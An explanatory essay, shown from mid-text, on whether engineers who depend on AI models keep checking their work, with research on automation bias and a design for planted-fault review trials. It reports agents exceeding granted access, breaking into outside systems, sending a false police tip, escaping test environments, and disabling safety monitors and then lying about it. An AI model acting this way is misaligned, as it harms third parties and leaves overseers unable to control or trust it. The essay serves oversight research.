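Keeping models away from the tests would also have a drawback. OpenAI now uses its models to inspect the instructions, tests and solutions in coding benchmarks, and says this reveals flaws that people could not previously look for at scale in practice. An engineer can check such a finding fairly easily, because the model points to a particular test, which the engineer can read. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check. In the example above, a model could correctly identify three broken tests and still overlook the time limit.

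Developers also use models to investigate incidents involving models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

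Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to get through them, so a review on this scale has to use a model.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of how well the search works. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also arose in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents that look different.

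### Staff impressions as safety evidence

Companies also use their employees' opinions as evidence about a model's abilities. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do AI research on its own, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the model's system card. None of them thought better tools could make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

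People who use a model every day know many of its weaknesses. But they may share a wrong impression of the model, for instance because they all give it the same kind of work, and consulting more of them wouldn't correct that.

Productivity estimates raise a similar problem. According to VibeCodeHQ, Anthropic polled 130 staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that its most capable models let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic has argued that AI would double the overall pace of its progress only if the productivity gain were roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

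Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if AI made people work about five times as fast, and puts the figure in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project at around eight times. If Anthropic's staff were working four times as fast, the company would already be close to doubling its overall progress by the author's guess, but far from it by Anthropic's own reasoning.

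The disagreement makes the accuracy of the staff estimate important. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when tasks had taken 19% longer, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because the trial used much weaker tools. Output also differs from speed, since staff may use AI to do extra work that adds little to the next model.

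In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then estimated, without relying on staff opinions alone, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the Risk Report, because models can score better on defined tasks without research as a whole moving faster.

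### Why everyday experience is a poor guide

People in the flight simulator became complacent about faults that anyone could see by looking at the right meter. An engineer who carefully checked every result would still miss some of the most important faults in a successor model.

Serious faults in a model may be too rare for an engineer to rule out just because they haven't seen any. If a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 100,000 sessions, an engineer who runs 5,000 sessions a year has only about a 5% chance of seeing it in a given year.

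A systematic fault can be common and still go unnoticed. If the current model always counts slow attempts as failures, all the tests it writes will agree with each other, so no inconsistency will reveal the error. A concealed fault is even harder to detect, because the model behaves differently when someone is likely to check. More checks of the same kind would then only produce more good results. In its post on auto mode, Anthropic said it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice, but that it tests every model for this before release.

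A shared tool also removes some of the protection that colleagues normally give each other. Ten engineers who examine a surprising score separately may think of ten explanations, but if they all ask Claude first, they may start from the same one. Each extra person then adds less of an independent check, as with several AI reviewers from one model family. This argument is based on how the work is organised, and apparently nobody has tested it on engineers at these companies.

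Researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for help less often. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of its main technical support channels and falling attendance at the sessions where specialists helped with experiments. One team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI presents this as a sign that agents are good at solving technical problems, which is probably true. But a specialist who heard the same odd complaint from six researchers could see that the complaints had a common cause, and an agent that helps each researcher separately may not make that connection.

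Faults can also grow from one model to the next. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment could compound, becoming "more frequent but less understood". In a simple model of this, a fault that appears in a share *r* of a model's work appears, *n* generations later, in

*r* × *g*ⁿ

where *g* is the change per generation. If *g* is 2, a fault in one of every 10,000 results reaches about one in 300 after five generations. If *g* is 0.5, because each round of training and testing removes half of it, the rate falls to one in 320,000. Using a model to build its successor is therefore not bound to make faults accumulate. It depends on whether people and tests remove them faster than the models pass them on, and no company appears to have published an estimate of that.

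### What internal use has revealed

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in auto mode by default. In its announcement of the mode, Anthropic described three internal incidents that auto mode's classifier stopped. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of programs and to delete model training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

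These cases show that agents doing ordinary work at an AI company can come close to causing serious damage. They don't show whether familiarity helped or hindered anyone, because the classifier acted before a person had to. Anthropic selected the cases to promote the product, so they provide no evidence about what the classifier missed.

An older incident log presents a more favorable picture of human oversight. It includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The 52 real cases of overreach that Anthropic used to test the classifier came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Some employees were clearly paying attention, although Anthropic did not publish how many cases belonged to each group.

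Employees' familiarity with their work also gives them an advantage over the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If an engineer says "clean up the PR" and the agent tries to overwrite the code's shared history, the engineer knows this is not what they meant. However, the collection can't show how often people missed such actions, because it wouldn't include any that nobody noticed.

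Familiarity with Claude did little to reveal the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. PBS reported in July that the earliest cases then known dated from April and that two of the affected organisations had not noticed them. The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months. In these tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured. The main human error was therefore trusting the set-up, and being more suspicious of Claude's everyday code would not have exposed it.

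The staff already knew something about the tendencies involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says that earlier system cards had described both. Anthropic's later assessment called the earlier examples milder. Staff had learned from experience to recognise the pattern, but they did not look for it in these transcripts until months later.

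Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

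In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Engineers were unlikely to discover the tip through their daily review of Claude's work, because a form sent to an outside website leaves no fault in the code they read. It is unknown whether confidence in the model also made anyone slower to look.

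Incidents at OpenAI show more directly the risk of relying on a model's account of its own work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safety monitoring during routine jobs in October 2026. When a user asked one agent whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said it had not, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

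The user's question is the clearest sign of critical distance in any of these incidents, because the user doubted the work enough to ask about the right thing. But asking the agent was a weak check because it relied on the agent's honesty. Reading the change itself would probably have answered the question without that reliance. For the same reason, Anthropic removes Claude's explanations of its actions from its classifier's input, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.

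### Whether daily users notice first

The best argument for trusting engineers to notice problems is that they see far more of a model's behavior than any test produces. In the earlier example, a serious fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If 1,000 engineers at the company each run 5,000 sessions a year, the fault will occur about 50 times a year. A formal test with 10,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing it even once.

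But about 950 of the engineers would never see the fault, and almost all the others would see it only once. Each of those would get one strange result among thousands of good ones and could easily dismiss it as a glitch. If one in ten recognised and reported it, the company would receive five reports, which might be enough if the same person read them all. Daily use can therefore give a company early warning of rare faults, as long as engineers report small oddities and somebody compares the reports.

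Heavy use doesn't seem to make people uncritical in general. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's interviewees complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the interviewees credited those to people, but they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. Someone who expects the model to overtake them may become less willing to overrule it, although the complaints about poor work suggest that this hasn't happened to everyone yet.

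Engineers who depend on a model have another reason to avoid bad news about it. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. If an engineer raises a serious doubt about agents the team values this highly, the team could lose access to them.

OpenAI has nevertheless accepted disruption to its own work. After a group of its agents escaped their test environments and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on the Astra model further, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by another 59% in a week. Teams offset about 85% of that fall by shifting computing power to other models. The company made these decisions after a public incident, so they don't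 show that individual engineers would speak up about a small one.

### Outsiders and a waiting period

No published study appears to have measured critical distance among engineers who use a model to build its successor. Companies have published how much their staff use agents, how often the agents succeed and what staff say about them, but not whether these engineers catch fewer faults than they used to or judge a model more leniently because they depend on it. Companies have instead begun to add safeguards that don't rely on the engineers' judgement, in the form of additional people and delays.

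Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The initial agreement for METR's review of the cybersecurity incidents ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. Outside researchers have also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found gaps.

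Embedded evaluators don't need Claude or Codex to meet an engineering team's deadline, so they have less reason to excuse a fault. The fourth break-in offers some support for involving them. Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts only when having to prepare material for METR made them look again, before METR had read any of it.

Even with access, evaluators may lack independent methods. Those who use the company's model to search its records may miss what the model misses, and those who interview staff partly depend on the impressions they are meant to check. Outsiders who stay for years may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Readers can't fully check the conclusion of METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

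In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The delay gives staff time to examine the model before it influences its successor and before their own projects depend on it.

Two weeks is enough to expose fairly common faults. If staff ran 50,000 sessions in that time, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would appear about 50 times, but one that occurs once in 100,000 would have only about a 40% chance of appearing. Engineers can also keep using the previous model for the same research during those two weeks, so any blind spot they have acquired from it remains.

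## Ways to keep people checking, and how well they work

The more promising ways to keep developers checking AI output change how developers work. They try to hold developers' attention, show them what they miss, preserve their skills, or make their judgement less dependent on the AI's. Telling developers to be careful probably won't help much, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that neither practice nor instructions are enough. Outside evaluators and waiting periods don't help a developer who has 20 agent-written changes to review by Friday. Psychologists have tested several of the more promising methods, mostly on students in simulators, while much of the advice for software teams is plausible but untested.

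### Planting known faults

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that rarely appear. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that officers get feedback on their responses and that the system records how many inserted threats each officer detects. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

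Planting targets gives people feedback that the job otherwise lacks, and it may also hold their attention by making threats seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only 25 of the 250 real displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. For some students all of these contained a T, and for the others half did. Both groups found more of the Ts in the real displays without raising more false alarms.

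The benefit was narrow, however. In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two letters made up 80% of the planted targets:

| Real target | Found without planted targets | Found with planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| The letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The improvement in the bottom row could be due to chance. In another experiment, planting some letters did not help people find a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. A software team that plants only missing permission checks might therefore get better at finding those but not at noticing a rounding mistake.

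The students also saw at least as many planted targets as real ones, and the extra displays added a fifth to their work in the first experiment and a third in the one shown in the table. A software team could hardly take on that much extra work, and the benefit may be much smaller if only one change in 40 contains a planted fault. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, but the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how much it helps.

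### Taking the task back for a while

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried another way to restore attention. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while software monitored the engine. In the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the software's failures. Some participants then had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than before.

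In one version of the experiment, everybody took the task back. In the other, only people who had monitored poorly did. Both versions worked. The second takes less time, but it requires knowing who is monitoring poorly, which a software team could learn only by planting faults or waiting for real ones. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often developers would need another one.

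The participants went back to doing the checks that the software had been doing. For a developer who relies on an AI reviewer, the closest equivalent is to occasionally review a change without seeing the AI's comments. If the team reveals the comments after the developer has decided, the developer also learns what they missed. Reviewing those changes takes longer.

### Experiencing failures in training

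Training can let people see an automated system fail before a failure does damage. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

All the students heard that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the others. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had also seen the aid miss faults in training.

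When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training. The training is therefore most useful when the first missed fault could do serious damage.

Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. About a fifth of these students had looked at all the information needed to reject the diagnosis, so more checking would not have helped them. Missed alarms had not made students more suspicious of diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when no alarm was showing.

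The groups were small, and the students took the test on the same day as the training. Still, the results suggest that training for developers should cover several kinds of failure, because seeing only one might not make them look for the others. A company could have developers work through recorded sessions in which an agent misread a request, ran a destructive command, wrote a test that repeated a mistake in its code, or falsely reported that it had finished. The exercise would take time and need updating as models change, and examples of faults that newer models rarely make could leave developers needlessly distrustful.

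### Accountability

A developer may skip a worthwhile check because someone else would bear most of the loss from a missed fault. In the earlier example, a $10 check is worthwhile for the company if more than 1.7% of changes have a serious fault, but a developer who bears a fifth of the loss benefits from it only if more than about 8% do. Holding developers accountable for missed faults narrows that gap, which gives them a reason to pay attention.

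Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose computer aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference.

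Professionals responded differently. In a simulated-flight study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already have so much responsibility that an experimenter can add little to it. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

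In software, this remedy usually means naming one person as the owner of each change. Developers seem willing to accept the role. In interviews for *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 20 of 24 participants wanted a developer to make the final judgement on a security finding. One pointed out that the assistant would not be held responsible. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) warns that responsibility can still become unclear when AI writes the code, finds the defects and proposes the fixes, because people remain formally accountable for judgements they have partly delegated.

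Naming an owner takes almost no effort, but owners need enough time to check and must be accountable for the right thing. The company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests made them accountable for volume. Harsh penalties could also backfire, because a developer who expects blame may fix a missed fault quietly, so colleagues don't learn from it.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

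The experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggested that a person who sees an AI's recommendation first may never form an independent view. To prevent this, a "cognitive forcing function" makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own decision first. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

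*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions with 199 participants. The functions reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the versions that helped most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which none of three forcing functions reduced bias from AI recommendations.

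A code review tool could hide the AI's findings until the reviewer has written down the riskiest part of the change and what might go wrong there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that the extra step could reduce careful thought if the deadline stays impossible. A team might therefore require this step only for risky changes. Simply making reviewers wait before they can approve a change seems less promising. In a visual search experiment that Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they had to wait before answering.

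Making a check easier is another way to get people to do it. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Developers should therefore be more likely to check an AI reviewer that supplies a failing test, which they can run in seconds, than one that supplies three paragraphs of reasoning.

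*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested three levels of AI explanation with 34 participants, who accepted or rejected code changes. Unexpectedly, the fullest explanations produced both the highest reported trust and the most rejections of the AI's recommendations. This could be healthy if the rejected recommendations were wrong, but the rejection rate alone can't show whether they were.

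### What software teams can change

Several common recommendations for working with agents draw on the same ideas, but with weaker evidence.

**Fewer, larger decisions.** To save people's attention for the decisions that deserve it, a team can replace frequent permission prompts with approval of a plan and a second decision before anything irreversible, and use technical limits to contain the agent's other actions. Users do reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but in Yan's experiment, removing harmless prompts did not by itself make people stricter about the others. Each mistake also does more damage when decisions are larger, because one careless approval may cover 30 actions, and the agent may depart from the plan afterwards. This makes the technical limits important, and developers want them. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, developers wanted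 agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses.

**Reading the diff.** An agent's summary can omit a mistake that is visible in the code, so developers who read the diff depend less on the summary. Reading it may also help them retain their knowledge of the code. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, participants who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to read the edits. Tools can encourage closer reading by making generated code slightly harder to use. *Flowcode* (2026), a programming environment for learners, has no copy button and leaves blanks in the generated code. One user said this made them read line by line. Professional developers might find this intolerable, and neither study measured how many faults people caught. Reading the diff also won't reveal an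 action that didn't change the code.

**A reviewer who did not direct the agent** is less likely to share the request's mistaken assumptions. As with AI reviewers, a second check helps most when it catches faults the first one misses, so the colleague should probably read the request and the code before the author's explanation. This takes up the colleague's time. Research on visual search is mixed on how much a second person helps when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite one study in which a second person reduced the extra misses that occur with rare targets and one in which a second person did not.

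**Regular work without AI** is meant to preserve skill, and it reduces output less than it might seem. Half a day every two weeks is 5% of a developer's time. If AI lets them produce 1.5 times as much, they still do two-thirds of their usual work in that half-day, so they lose about 1.7% of their output. Nobody knows whether half a day is enough. Developers should probably spend part of it looking for faults, since writing code by hand doesn't practise quite the same skill as reviewing it. Many will resist, as METR found when participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Asking an assistant only about concepts may be a more acceptable way to keep learning.

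### Measuring a team's catch rate

A team can use planted faults to test whether any of these measures helps. Suppose a payments team wants to know whether reviewers catch more faults when they can't see the AI's comments until they have decided. Each month, an engineer who doesn't review for the team copies ten agent-written changes and puts one realistic fault in each copy. The reviewer sees the AI's comments immediately for five randomly chosen copies and after the decision for the other five. The team records whether the reviewer flagged the planted fault before being shown where it was, and how often reviewers objected to sound code.

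If the AI reviewer's comments point out the planted fault, the team is measuring the person and the AI together. To learn how well people catch what the AI misses, the engineer should plant only faults that the AI reviewer has already failed to find.

The number of planted faults needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For catch rates of 50% and 30%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 90. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

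| Catch rates to tell apart | Planted faults per condition | Time at ten faults a month in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | About 36 | 7 months |
| 50% and 30% | About 90 | 18 months |
| 50% and 40% | About 385 | Over 6 years |

A small team therefore has to pool its results over many months or join with others. Six similar teams could plant the middle row's 180 faults in three months. Both conditions should run in the same months, because a new model would otherwise arrive between the "before" and "after" periods. Each reviewer should also work under both, so that one unusually careful person doesn't distort the comparison.

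A single month's result is almost useless. If reviewers catch three of ten planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%. An individual reviewer might see only one planted fault a month, so a manager can't fairly use the results to rank people. Airports do rank their officers this way, but those officers see far more test images.

The team must also make sure the planted faults never ship. An airport's fake gun exists only in the picture, but a planted fault is real code, and approving a pull request normally leads to a merge. The faulty copy should sit on a branch that cannot be merged, whatever the reviewer decides, and have no access to live systems. Somebody outside the review should keep a list of every planted fault. After the reviewer decides, the team should tell them about the fault and review the original change separately. Before each release, an automated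 check should search for the planted code, in case a colleague or an agent has copied it elsewhere.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 test images. The officers judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. They found 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a bag. Officers at the airport caught 88% of test images overall. If they had caught every unrealistic one, their rate on the others would have been about 82%. An officer who learns to look for signs of editing could score well on the tests and still miss a real weapon.

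A planted fault might stand out because its style differs from the surrounding code or because it contradicts the pull request's description. Faults adapted from the team's own past incidents to fit new code should be harder to recognise as plants, and using a wide variety would also reduce the risk that reviewers get better at catching only one kind. After revealing each planted fault, the team can ask whether the reviewer suspected a test and leave out the plants that people often recognise. Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but they should report every suspected fault in the same way, because someone who dismisses a strange line as "probably a test" might let a real fault through.
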